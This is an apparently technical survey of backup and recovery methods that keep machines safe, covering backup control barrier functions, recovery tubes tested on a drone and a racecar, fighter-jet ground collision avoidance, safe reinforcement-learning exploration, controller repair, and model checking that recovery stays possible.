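### Are backup filters too cautious?

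A common objection is that these filters interrupt controllers that were doing nothing dangerous. Kim and colleagues say this happens because the filters test whether the backup manoeuvre would work, not whether the normal controller would stay safe by itself.

One of their simulations shows this on a five-lane road. The car is driving in a clear lane, and its backup policy is to move to an empty lane farther to the side, but another vehicle occupies the lane in between. The car could safely stay where it is, but the backup control barrier function and model predictive shielding both make it change lanes. Gatekeeper finds that the car can continue for longer before it needs the backup, so it does not force a lane change.

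In another simulation, a robot has to travel along a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through it at twice the robot's top speed. The robot can hide in a pocket at the side. Under gatekeeper, it hides once, lets the obstacle pass and then drives to the goal. Under the other two filters, it keeps retreating to the pocket and never gets there. The percentages in this table are averages over five trials with random starting conditions:

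| Filter | Normal controller in charge, hallway | Reached the goal, hallway | Normal controller in charge, road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

Gatekeeper's search took about 11 milliseconds per decision in the hallway. Simulating all the delays in parallel cut this to 1.3 milliseconds, about as fast as model predictive shielding.

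These results show that much of the caution comes from the switching rule and that a better rule can remove it. The general size of the benefit is still unclear because there were few trials and the scenarios suit gatekeeper, which one of the researchers, Dimitra Panagou, helped invent. Gatekeeper loses most of its advantage if its search is too short. At the fire door, a search limited to half a second would find no safe delay, so the robot would brake. No switching rule can make up for a poor backup policy or an inaccurate model.

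### Planning the backup along with the route

A planner can also include the backup in its own calculations. Model predictive control plans a few seconds of motion, carries out the first command, then plans again. Derajić points out that such a plan can satisfy every constraint and still end with the machine moving at high speed just in front of an obstacle.

In *Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance*, Studt and Schildbach (2026) have each robot compute two plans that share their first command. One plan heads for the goal, while the other brings the robot to a safe resting state inside a region reserved for it. After the robot carries out the shared command, the rest of the second plan is still a valid way to stop, so the robot always has a backup even if it can't find a better plan.

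The robots do not exchange plans. Each one computes the others' reserved regions from their observed states, using a rule they all follow. The regions never overlap, and a robot keeps its old region if it can't safely adopt a new one. If two robots approach each other at 4 m/s and each needs 4 m to stop, they must therefore be at least 8 m apart, plus an allowance for their size. Studt and Schildbach prove that the robots never collide, but the proof assumes a perfect model, exact measurements and synchronised clocks. They tested the method only in simulation.

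### Certifying the recovery instead of the normal controller

Safety proofs usually show that the normal controller will always keep the machine inside a safe set, which requires a model that is accurate throughout that set. Berrueta and colleagues argue that for a fast machine, only the recovery mode should be certified, because the machine performs best near its limits, where tyres start to slide and models are least reliable. The normal controller can then be aggressive, experimental or learned, as long as the machine can still recover.

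Backup filters also make the safety proof depend on the recovery policy. Berrueta and colleagues object that checking whether a state belongs to the recoverable set gives only a yes or no. The check does not show how quickly the machine will recover or how much disturbance it can withstand.

Their alternative is a "recovery tube". It surrounds the route that the recovery mode is meant to follow and contains every state within a distance r of the machine's planned state at that moment. This distance combines errors in position, speed and other variables into one number. Engineers must verify two conditions before the machine runs:

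- Inside the tube, the recovery mode makes neighbouring trajectories converge at a rate of at least γ.
- Every state in the tube is safe, and the recovery mode never demands more there than the motors, brakes or steering can deliver.

According to the main theorem, if the machine switches to the recovery mode anywhere inside the tube, its distance from the route shrinks at least exponentially, from L at the switch to at most Le^(−γt) after t seconds. The machine therefore never leaves the tube, and so never reaches a banned state. With γ = 0.5 per second, the distance at least halves every 1.4 seconds.

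A second theorem covers wind, model errors and other disturbances. Suppose they can increase the machine's distance from the route by at most d per second. At the edge of the tube, the recovery mode reduces this distance by at least γr per second, so the machine stays inside if d ≤ γr. The disturbances may prevent the machine from returning exactly to the route, but its distance eventually settles to at most about d/γ. With γ = 0.5, r = 1 and d = 0.2, this limit is 0.4. If d were more than 0.5, the theorem would not guarantee that the machine stays in the tube.

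While the normal controller is running, a monitor predicts when the machine would first leave the tube and schedules a switch to the recovery mode before then. Every switching time up to that moment is safe, so the monitor picks one that should make the handover smooth and effective. A poor choice reduces performance but does not make the switch unsafe. The guarantee covers a single switch to the recovery mode. Returning to the normal controller needs a separate safety check, which Berrueta and colleagues leave to future work.

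Tubes can also be too cautious, because the machine has to switch at the edge of the tube even if it could recover from farther out. In a two-variable example where the researchers could calculate the exact safe set, their best tube covered 82.9% of that set's area. The recoverable set of a backup control barrier function covered about 63% with a short horizon and needed a horizon almost twice as long to match the tube.

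### Tests on a drone and a racecar

Berrueta and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated quadrotor drone, which had to fly about 12 m past an obstacle of uncertain size. The obstacle's radius was between 0.66 m and 0.80 m, depending on direction. The normal controller followed a fast route planned for a radius of only 0.30 m, while the recovery mode used the full 0.80 m. Each of the 20 trials used the same obstacle and gusts of wind for every method.

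| Method | Trials without a collision | Average time | Smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Backup control barrier function | 20 of 20 | 6.7 s | 0.227 m |
| Recovery tube | 20 of 20 | 5.2 s | 0.146 m |

The first row is weak evidence about control barrier functions in general, because the researchers gave this filter the 0.30 m radius. The other two methods are fairer to compare because they used the same fast route and recovery mode. With the recovery tube, the drone was 22.5% faster on average but passed closer to the obstacle. In seven trials the drone reached the edge of the tube before the planned switch, and switching there worked every time.

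The researchers checked the conditions of the first theorem for all 20 tubes by dividing them into more than 350,000 cells. The resulting guarantee is modest. The tubes let the drone stray at most 8 cm from the recovery route, so it had to switch before the fast route diverged much from the safe one. The proven convergence rate was 0.14 per second, which halves the distance only about every five seconds, roughly the length of the flight. The drone also stayed in its tube during gusts stronger than the second theorem allows, but the theorem did not guarantee this experimental result.

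The second test used a full-size IndyNXT racecar on a wet track in the United States, at speeds of up to 20 m/s. The normal controller followed an aggressive racing line, and the recovery mode followed a conservative one. The monitor tracked the car's sideways distance from the conservative line and how fast that distance was changing. The tube allowed a distance of up to 1.41 m if it was not changing, or a rate of change of up to 0.82 m/s if the car was exactly on the line.

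During a 30-minute run, the monitor triggered eight recoveries. In one of them, it predicted a violation 1.68 seconds ahead and scheduled the switch for 0.93 seconds before the violation. The total error, which is the sideways distance in metres plus the drift in metres per second, was between 0.25 and 0.80 just before the switches, with a median of 0.38. After every recovery it was below 0.09, with a median of 0.04.

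This shows that the method can run in real time on a real car, but it is weaker evidence that the method prevents crashes. Berrueta and colleagues report no comparison run without the monitor, so it is unclear how many of the eight corners would have ended in a spin. The car's computer used approximations instead of the exact calculations. The guarantee also assumes that the recovery controller still converges on a wet track and that two numbers are enough to predict the sideways error. The car evidently returned to its aggressive line between recoveries, which the theorems do not cover.

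### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Military aviation has the longest service record for a backup controller. Fighter pilots can fly a working aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness in a tight turn, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16.

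The Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent aircraft from crashing into the ground. According to Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, the system constantly compares the aircraft's speed and position with a digital map of the terrain. If it detects an imminent collision, it takes control and pulls the aircraft up. The pilot is the normal controller, whom engineers cannot certify, and the pull-up is the backup policy.

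The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the count at 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one survivor, a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness in an F-16, and how the system flew the avoidance manoeuvre for him.

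These cases are strong evidence that a simple backup policy can work in real use, even when the normal controller has failed completely. The laboratory also says that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, but that figure is an expected capability. Confirming it would require a count of the crashes that still happened as well as the count of saves.

Excessive caution would be a serious fault in this system, because fighter pilots often have to fly low and fast. Air Combat Command therefore requires it to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Checking how well the system meets this requirement would take a record of unnecessary pull-ups, which the number of saves does not provide.

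The use of Auto GCAS is still spreading. The F-35 received it in 2019, and Weber expects it to protect more than 3,200 F-35s eventually. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026) reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to Super Hornets and Growlers. In December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported that Israel's F-16s would soon get it.

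## Learning without losing the way back

The methods described so far rely on a model of where each action can lead, so a planner can find traps before the agent moves. An agent in unfamiliar surroundings has to explore to build such a model. Suppose the warehouse robot does not know whether the side room has an exit. It could go in to find out, but if there is no exit, it will already be trapped.

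Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) noted that most exploration algorithms with proven guarantees assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. This assumption fails for a helicopter learning to fly, because it cannot undo a crash.

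### Returning with a chosen probability

Moldovan and Abbeel proposed a weaker condition. The agent starts at a home state s₀ and explores until someone recalls it at an unpredictable time. Its exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy such that

P(the agent gets back to s₀ after the recall) ≥ δ.

The designer chooses δ, for example 0.98. The probability covers chance events, the time of the recall and the agent's uncertainty about the world. The agent represents this uncertainty as a belief, which gives each possible model a probability.

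The agent has to pick a return policy without knowing which model is true. Suppose the side room has two doors, one to the corridor and one to a lift shaft, and the robot cannot tell them apart. A way out certainly exists, but the robot has only an even chance of choosing the right door.

Averaging the possible models does not work either. Suppose the room has one door, and the robot believes with probability 0.8 that it opens from the inside. If it doesn't, pushing again won't help, as with the jammed door button, so the real chance of return is 0.8. In the averaged model, however, each push has an independent 0.8 chance of success, so a robot that keeps pushing is sure to get out eventually.

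Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The proof turns 3SAT, a standard logic problem, into a route home. Solving 3SAT means deciding whether some choice of true and false for each letter satisfies every condition in a list, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Each condition becomes a stretch of the route with three parallel passages, and a passage is open only if its part of the condition holds. The agent does not know which letters are true. It has some chance of getting home exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution, so a fast way to decide whether a δ-safe policy exists would also solve 3SAT quickly.

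Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use the averaged model but subtract a penalty each time the agent relies on an uncertain step. If a step either always works or never does, and p is the probability that it works, the penalty is 2p(1 − p). For the door, p is 0.8, so the penalty is 0.32 per push. In the averaged model, the agent needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 pushes on average, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the estimated chance of return is 0.6.

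The true chance is 0.8. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that the estimate is never too high, so the planner never accepts a policy that fails the condition. But it may reject policies that meet the condition, and the agent then explores less than it safely could.

They tested the method on a map of Mars divided into 20 m squares. The simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°, so it could not climb back up many of the slopes it drove down. Without the safety condition, it soon got stuck in a crater and could explore no further. With the condition set at δ = 0.98, it removed more than twice as much uncertainty about the terrain as it did without the condition, and at δ = 0.70 about eleven times as much.

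### Growing a region known to be safe

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, made the problem easier by assuming that the agent knows where its moves lead. It only has to learn which states are safe. Each state has an unknown safety value, which must be at least h, and the agent can measure this value when it visits. The agent starts in a small region that it knows to be safe and enlarges it in rounds:

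1. From its measurements, the agent calculates a range that very probably contains each state's safety value. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose margin of error grows with distance from the measurements.
2. It certifies a state if a state in the current region is safe enough and close enough. If safety values change by at most L per unit of distance, a state at distance d passes if the lower end of the known state's range is at least h + Ld.
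3. It adds a certified state to the region only if it can get there in one step from the region and return through certified states.
4. It travels to the most uncertain state whose measurement could enlarge the region, takes a measurement and starts again.

Suppose the warehouse robot has unlimited charge but does not know how much grip the floor has. It needs a grip of at least 3, and grip changes by at most 1 from one position to the next. If the grip at position 2 is at least 5, it must be at least 4 at position 3 and at least 3 in the side room. The side room therefore passes the second step but fails the third because it has no exit.

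Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ (where δ is the accepted chance of failure), the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually finds the whole region it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. This guarantee covers the entire exploration, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's applies to each planning step separately, which lets the risk build up over a long mission. The proof requires deterministic moves, a safe starting region and a known limit on how sharply safety values vary.

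In a simulation on 120 m by 70 m of Martian terrain, the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach without attempting a slope that was too steep. Without the return test, it soon got stuck. When it kept the return test but ignored the slopes, it drove over the edge of a crater. The simulation shows that the method can work in practice, but the theorem does not cover it, because the simulation used narrower margins of error than the theorem requires. The required margins made the rover too cautious.

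### Random moves, faster estimates and unknown dynamics

Recent work has relaxed several of these assumptions. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extended the return test to moves with random results, such as those of a rover that skids on sand. A state passes if some action might bring the robot closer to the known region and cannot take it outside the certified states. A skid could still land the robot in a state that failed the test, so the planner deletes the failed states and tests the rest again until no more fail, as it did in the warehouse. From any remaining state, the robot can get back with probability 1, provided the certified states are safe.

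The version for continuous spaces drops the return test, because keeping track of complicated sets in such spaces is too difficult. The robot should stay safe but may get stuck. If it does, the planner can require less confidence before treating a state as safe, which sacrifices some safety to finish the task. The return guarantee also fails when a robot pushes several unknown objects around a table, because a moved object can block the way back.

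Gaussian processes are also slow, since the time for an update grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) keeps the return test but replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes constant time to update. In a test on Martian terrain, the new method explored in 0.79 seconds with no safety violations, while a method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. The paper also reports 1,979 certified states for the new method and 674 for the older one, but the stated map has only 40 × 40 = 1,600 squares, so this comparison is unreliable.

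If the simpler estimate averages measurements up to a distance λ away, its margin of error never falls below Lλ, however many measurements the robot takes. The robot may therefore remain barred from states close to the safety limit. The method also needs more measurements than its predecessor.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) addresses the harder case in which a machine's motion cannot be predicted exactly. Its algorithm, SageDynX, keeps every model of the motion that fits the data so far. Each exploration plan must obey the safety limits and end in a known safe set under all of these models. Under at least one model, it must also pass through a state where the models still disagree substantially. The machine then either reaches that state and gets a useful measurement, or ends up somewhere else, which shows that some of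 the models were wrong.

The machine always has a plan that leads back to the safe set, but rarely has to carry it out. After a useful measurement, it plans again from its current state, much as in model predictive shielding. It can therefore learn in one continuous run, whereas many earlier methods need someone to return the machine to its starting state.

Prajapat and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the machine stays within its safety limits throughout and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, limited noise and a starting set that a known controller can stay inside under every remaining model. The machine must start with a fairly accurate model of its dynamics within that set. The time needed to find the policy may grow exponentially with the length of the plans. In simulations of a racing car and a drone, the algorithm's cumulative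 error was about a tenth that of two simpler methods, and it planned the car's commands in about 32 milliseconds.

Even with perfect planning, an agent that explores cautiously will never find a safe manoeuvre if the only way to discover it is to try others that might be unsafe.

### Learned recovery and reset policies

An agent can also learn how to recover. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier method, *Leave No Trace* by Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues, which trains a reset policy alongside the task policy. The reset policy learns to return the agent to its starting states, and the task policy learns only behaviour that the reset policy can undo. Thananjeyan and colleagues thought a full reset was often impractical or inefficient, so their recovery policy only steers the agent to a nearby safe state.

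Recovery RL adds a "safety critic", a neural network that estimates the risk of a future violation. Before the main training, the critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded examples of violations. Whenever the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The task policy is then trained as if its own proposal had produced the result, because otherwise it might keep proposing the same dangerous action.

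In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL traded off successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method, and on a physical robot it was three times more efficient. These are improvements in average performance, and violations still occur during training. The method protects the agent only if the critic's estimates are accurate and the recovery policy reduces the risk.

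The critic also gives less weight to violations further in the future. If each step reduces the weight by 10%, a violation that is certain to happen 20 steps from now counts as a risk of only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Because the critic estimates only the risk of violations, it assigns no risk to the side room.

Derajić trains such a network on computed Hamilton-Jacobi solutions instead of recorded violations, so no machine has to crash. The network predicts only a correction, which the program subtracts from the distance to the nearest obstacle. The correction is never negative, so even a badly trained network cannot mark a position inside a mapped obstacle as safe. It can still be wrong about when the machine must start braking. A search over extreme commands provides training data for machines with up to 13 variables, which is too many for the usual grid.

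Prajapat and colleagues point out that standard methods for learning under constraints usually guarantee safety only for the finished policy, and often only on average. The methods in this table differ in what they guarantee during learning.

| Method | Guarantee during learning | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | A return with at least the chosen probability, for each planning step | An accurate belief about the possible models |
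| Turchetta and colleagues; Murali and colleagues | With high probability, no unsafe states and always a way back | Known moves with certain results, smoothly varying safety values, a safe start |
| Shinde and colleagues, finite version | The same, with random moves | Known probabilities for each move, smoothly varying safety values, a safe start |
| Prajapat and colleagues | The same, with unknown dynamics | Smooth dynamics, limited noise, a safe starting set |
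| Thananjeyan and colleagues | None | Examples of violations to learn from |

### Repairing a controller after training

Engineers can also train a controller in a simulator, where crashes are harmless, and verify it before use. If verification fails, they have to find the decision that caused the problem, which may come many steps before the crash. The machine may be in a "losing" state, where a violation is unavoidable, well before it crashes, like the robot 3 m from the wall at 4 m/s.

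Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, introduced a method called ReachECO that finds and changes these earlier decisions. It works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each cell. The repair has five steps:

1. The program starts with all the initial states and calculates, step by step, a set of boxes that contains every state the machine could reach. It looks for a box where the controller's action could lead to an unsafe state or a known losing state.
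2. For that box, it tries other actions. An action passes if it is safe now and every box it could lead to also has a safe action, for as many steps as the search requires.
3. If no action passes, the program goes back one step and looks for a safe continuation that is one step longer. It can also add states to the losing set once it has proved that they are losing, which saves work later.
4. Two repairs may need different actions in the same cell. A solver therefore looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs together, and prefers small changes to the original controller.
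5. The program verifies the new controller, starting from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The repair is a small addition to the controller's circuit that corrects the output in the chosen cells and leaves every other cell unchanged. Retraining can change behaviour anywhere and introduce new failures.

Any controller that ReachECO returns is safe for the number of steps checked, or forever if the boxes eventually stop covering new states. The method always finishes. It also finds a repair whenever one exists among the actions it tries, provided the boxes are precise enough to prove the repair safe and the solver has enough time.

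| Benchmark | Controllers certified | Time to repair and verify | Cells changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 5 of 5 | 19 seconds on average | 12.6% on average |
| Docking | 3 of 3 | 15 to 65 minutes | 0, 5 and 3,309 |
| Car avoiding two obstacles | 1 of 1 | 42 seconds | 39 |

In the car-following test, the only safety information ReachECO had was that a collision was unsafe, and full braking was the only alternative action it tried. The repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. A method that retrained the controller using only the same safety information never achieved a perfect safety record. On a smaller version of the problem, learning the losing states during the repair cut the average time from 163 seconds to 29, and giving the program the exact losing set from the start cut it to 3.

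The obstacle-avoiding car had no violations in 1,000 simulated drives before its repair, but verification found a possible collision after three steps. The danger may have been real but rare, since 1,000 clean drives cannot rule out a failure rate of two or three in a thousand. Or the collision may have been impossible and appeared only because the boxes include some states the car can never reach. The repair removes the problem in either case, but if the collision was impossible, it changes a controller that was already safe.

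ReachECO's guarantee covers only the finished controller, and it depends on a correct model of the machine. If the controller keeps learning after the repair, engineers have to verify it again. So far, the method has been tested only on systems with few variables.

The guarantee a certificate provides also depends on the task. For docking, verification followed the possible states for more than 850 steps, until all of them had reached the goal. For car-following, it proved only that the cars never collide. A certificate like the second would not rule out the warehouse robot entering the side room.

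## Checking that recovery is always possible

To rule out the side room, engineers have to check the path-back property itself, AG EF return. They can do this automatically with a model checker, a program that examines every state of a finite model and decides whether a temporal-logic formula is true. The check is worth running even after a planner has computed a safe set, because the planner or the finished controller may contain a mistake.

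### A search backwards and a search forwards

In 1986 Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, described a procedure that labels each state with the parts of a formula that are true there, starting with the shortest parts. For AG EF return, it amounts to three steps:

1. Label every state in the return set "can return".
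2. Give the same label to every state that has a transition to a labelled state. Repeat until a full pass adds no labels.
3. Search forwards from the starting state. If the search meets an unlabelled state, the formula is false. Otherwise it is true.

The first two steps compute EF return. Tripakis (2019), in *CTL Model Checking*, writes the result as

EF p = p ∪ pre(p) ∪ pre(pre(p)) ∪ …,

where p stands for the set of states in which p holds, and pre(X) is the set of states with a transition into X. The passes must come to an end because the model has a finite number of states.

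The planner's path test uses the same backward search as a model checker, but it deletes the states that fail instead of only reporting whether the system meets the requirement.

The warehouse robot without a supervisor has 46 states and 114 transitions. CTL assumes that every state has a next state, so the modeller also gives each of the four flat-battery states a loop to itself. The backward search then goes as follows:

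| Pass | States labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The dock, at any battery level | 9 |
| 1 | (1, b) with b ≥ 1 | 17 |
| 2 | (2, b) with b ≥ 2 | 24 |
| 3 | (3, b) with b ≥ 3 | 30 |
| 4 | (4, b) with b ≥ 4 | 35 |
| 5 | None | 35 |

The 11 unlabelled states are the side room and the ten corridor states with b < x. The forward search starts at the dock with a full battery and reaches the side room in four actions, moving through (1, 7), (2, 6) and (3, 5) and then stepping into the room. No shorter route leads to an unlabelled state, so this is the shortest counterexample.

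The formula is still false when the room is locked. In the shortest counterexample, which has five actions, the robot drives to (4, 4) and waits once. This leaves it at (4, 3), one unit short of the charge it needs to get home.

With the supervisor's three rules in place, the checker has to repeat the backward search on the supervised model. The labelled states keep their labels because the supervisor never blocks a move towards the dock. The forward search then reaches no unlabelled state.

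Clarke and colleagues proved that the running time grows in proportion to the length of the formula multiplied by the number of states and transitions. Their program checked machines with several hundred states in seconds.

EF return can hold even when every route back passes through a banned state. This cannot happen if the model also satisfies AG ¬banned, because then no reachable state is banned. Otherwise, the engineer can check the stricter formula AG E[¬banned U return] with a backward search that skips banned states. Clarke and colleagues give the search for this "until" form, and the search for EF is the special case that skips no states.

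### What a counterexample has to contain

A single run is enough to refute an LTL formula. A failed AG EF formula also comes with a path, from the starting state to a trapped one, but the path does not show that the last state is a trap. *Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples* (Rensink, 2026) works out what else is needed. To prove that the last state is a trap, the evidence must include every transition out of every state reachable from it, whereas a single path home is enough to prove that recovery is possible.

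For the side room, this second part is one state with one loop. For (4, 3) with the room locked, it consists of all ten states with b < x and all their exits. Even if a log records the robot driving to (4, 3) and running out of charge before it returns, someone still has to check the other exits to know that it could not have returned.

Model-checking tools often print only the path. The PRISM manual page *Non-probabilistic Properties* describes the output for a failed formula of the form A [ G "inv" ] as a path to a state where "inv" is false. An engineer who gets such a path for the warehouse still has to find out why (4, 3) is a trap, and can do so from the unlabelled states in the backward search.

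Recovery is always possible only if every reachable state has a path back, so no single path can prove it. A thousand safe returns show only that the robot could return from the states it visited. But Rensink proved that the evidence for one formula can always fit into a single diagram covering every state, and noted that the checker can record it without extra computation. Each time the backward search labels a state, it records the transition that justified the label. If the search works outwards one step at a time, following these transitions gives a shortest path back.

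In the warehouse, every such note in the corridor reads "move towards the dock". A successful check therefore produces a recovery policy, provided that each recorded transition is an action the agent controls and has only one possible result.

### Adding faults to the model

A model of normal operation can't be used to check recovery from faults, so the engineer has to add the faults to the model first. The engineer represents each fault as an extra transition with a condition for when it can happen, and adds a flag or counter if the specification limits how often it can happen.

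The forward search should follow faults, because a fault may carry the agent to a state it would never reach by itself, but the backward search should ignore them, because recovery should not depend on another fault. In a comment on his paper about possibility properties, Lamport pointed out that he could withdraw money from a cash machine without having an account if a medium-sized meteorite hit it. A backward search that included meteorite strikes would therefore label him as able to withdraw money.

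The supervised robot keeps b ≥ x. To model the fault that drains one extra unit at most once per trip, we add a flag r that is 1 while the loss can still happen. This doubles the model to at most 92 states. The check then fails after five steps, because the robot makes four moves to (4, 4), as its supervisor allows, and the fault takes it to (4, 3). The check succeeds with the stricter supervisor, which keeps b ≥ x + r in the corridor.

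The engineer should also confirm that the fault occurs in some run of the model. If a mistyped condition allowed the loss only at position 5, the first supervisor would also pass the check.

### Models with too many states to list

Symbolic model checking, like CIF's synthesis tool, works on whole sets of states. A common method stores each set as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a compact chart of yes-or-no questions about the state's variables. Each pass of the backward search is then one operation on a diagram. Tripakis explains that the checker finishes by testing whether any starting state lies outside the set where the formula holds. In the warehouse, the final set is "not in the side room, and b ≥ x", and this description is the same length whether the corridor has five positions or a thousand.

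Diagrams can still grow too large. Property-directed reachability (IC3) avoids building the full set of reachable states. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (Claessen, Kilhamn and colleagues, 2017) describes how the method proves that a system never enters a bad state. The method keeps a series of estimates R₀, R₁, R₂, …, where Rₖ contains every state the system can reach within k steps and possibly others. If Rₖ contains a bad state, a logic solver looks for a state in Rₖ₋₁ that leads to it.

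- If there is none, the method removes the bad state from the estimate.
- If there is one, that earlier state counts as bad too, and the solver looks for a state that leads to it in turn.
- If the chain gets back to the start, it is a counterexample.
- If two neighbouring estimates become identical, the system is safe.

Suppose we use the method to prove that the supervised robot, with the side room locked, never goes flat in the corridor. Tracing predecessors back from the banned state (1, 0) gives (2, 1), then (3, 2), then (4, 3). The supervisor permits no action that leads into (4, 3), so the solver can rule out that state and then the rest of the chain. It rules out the other six states with b < x in the same way. The method thus derives the earlier condition b ≥ x from a requirement about flat batteries alone.

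Claessen and colleagues adapted the procedure to build supervisors. When a controllable event leads to a bad state, their algorithm blocks the event. When the event is uncontrollable, the algorithm marks the preceding state as bad too. They limited the algorithm to safety, so it does not ensure that the system can recover. But an engineer who already has a formula for the states from which the system can recover can use property-directed reachability to prove that it stays within them.

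### Proofs that cover infinitely many states

A backward search may never finish if the model has infinitely many states. In Lamport's example, where x and y can be any whole numbers and y must always be able to reach 17, each pass labels states one step farther away and there are always more. A proof can deal with all of them at once if someone finds two things: a condition I, called an invariant, and a rank r, which gives each state a whole number of zero or more. They must satisfy four requirements:

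1. I holds in the starting state.
2. Every step preserves I, including faults and other people's actions.
3. Wherever I holds and r is above zero, some recovery step lowers r.
4. Wherever I holds and r is zero, the state is in the return set.

The rank cannot fall forever, so repeated recovery steps must reach the return set. For the supervised robot, I is "not in the side room, and b ≥ x", and r is x, the distance to the dock. A move towards the dock lowers x and, as in the planner's safety test, keeps b ≥ x true. The argument does not depend on the corridor's length or the battery's size, so one proof covers every such warehouse.

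In Lamport's example, the condition I can simply be that x and y are whole numbers. The system can change y only while x is 0, so the rank r is |x| + |y − 17|, or 0 once y is 17. From x = 5 and y = 20, the target is eight steps away. Lamport also used the smallest number of steps to the target as the rank in a general proof that his method is complete. This means the method can establish every true statement of the form "always possibly P" about a system written in his logic, TLA, as long as the prover can establish the necessary facts about individual steps. The theorem guarantees that a proof exists, but someone still has to find a usable I and r.

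The third requirement is that at least one available step lowers the rank, which is enough for AG EF. If the robot must be able to force its return, that step must be one of its own actions, and every possible outcome of the action must lower the rank. The robot must also have enough time to act before the environment interferes.

### How often the robot gets home

Suppose each move has a 1% chance of using two units of charge instead of one, independently of the other moves. A robot that needs two units and has only one runs out of charge before it arrives. An ordinary model checker reports only that the robot can get stranded, while a probabilistic one calculates how likely this is.

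Each state's chance of success is the average of the chances in the states that can follow, weighted by how likely each is. From (1, 1) the chance of reaching the dock is 0.99. From (2, 2) it is 0.99², because a move that used double the usual charge would leave the robot flat at position 1. From (4, 4) it is 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. A trip to position 4 and back takes eight moves and uses the whole battery, so it succeeds with probability 0.99⁸, or about 0.92. When a model contains loops, the chances depend on one another, so the program solves the equations together.

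The numbers also allow a comparison of plans:

| Plan | Completes the trip | Gets stranded |
|---|---|---|
| Position 4, pressing on regardless | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| Position 4, turning back if a move on the way out uses extra charge | 92.3% | 4.8% |
| Position 3 | 99.998% | 0.002% |

Turning back early saves more than a third of the robots that would have been stranded, without losing any successful trips, since the trips it cuts short would have failed anyway. Going only as far as position 3 leaves two spare units and lowers the risk to about one trip in 51,000. Small risks also add up over many trips. A robot that makes 100 trips to position 4 and never turns back early has about a 0.03% chance of completing all of them.

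PRISM is a probabilistic model checker that also accepts the ordinary "for all paths" and "there exists a path" operators, which don't measure how likely a path is. "There exists a path to the dock" is true at (4, 4), where the chance of getting home is 96%, and it would still be true if the chance were one in a million.

### The Remote Agent, before and after its flight

In May 1999 an AI system called the Remote Agent took control of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. One of its three parts made plans, another diagnosed failures and suggested recovery actions, and the third, the Executive, carried out the plans. NASA researchers had used a model checker on part of the Executive two years earlier, so we can compare what the checker found with what went wrong in flight. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes both.

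The Executive ran many tasks at once. A task that needed some condition on board, such as a camera being on, "locked" that condition so that no other task could change it. If a locked condition failed anyway, a background process called the daemon had to detect the failure and start the recovery. The researchers modelled about 3,000 lines of Lisp code in 500 lines of Promela, the input language of the model checker SPIN. Their model included faults by letting the environment break a locked condition at any moment.

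They checked two properties. The release property required every task to release its locks before it ended. The abort property required that, whenever a locked condition failed, all the tasks relying on it would eventually be stopped. SPIN uses LTL, which cannot express AG EF, but the abort property is stronger in one respect because it requires recovery to happen on every run, not just be possible.

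The check revealed five errors. One violated the release property, three violated the abort property, and one made the program do some work twice. In the release error, the daemon could interrupt a task just as it was about to give up a lock, and the task then ended with the lock still in place. One of the abort errors depended on even finer timing:

1. The daemon compares the locks with the conditions on board and finds nothing wrong.
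2. It checks a counter for new events, sees none and decides to sleep until the next one.
3. Before it falls asleep, a locked condition fails and the event counter goes up.
4. The daemon goes to sleep as decided. It has missed the event that should have woken it.

The researchers suggested making the check and the decision to sleep a single step that nothing could interrupt.

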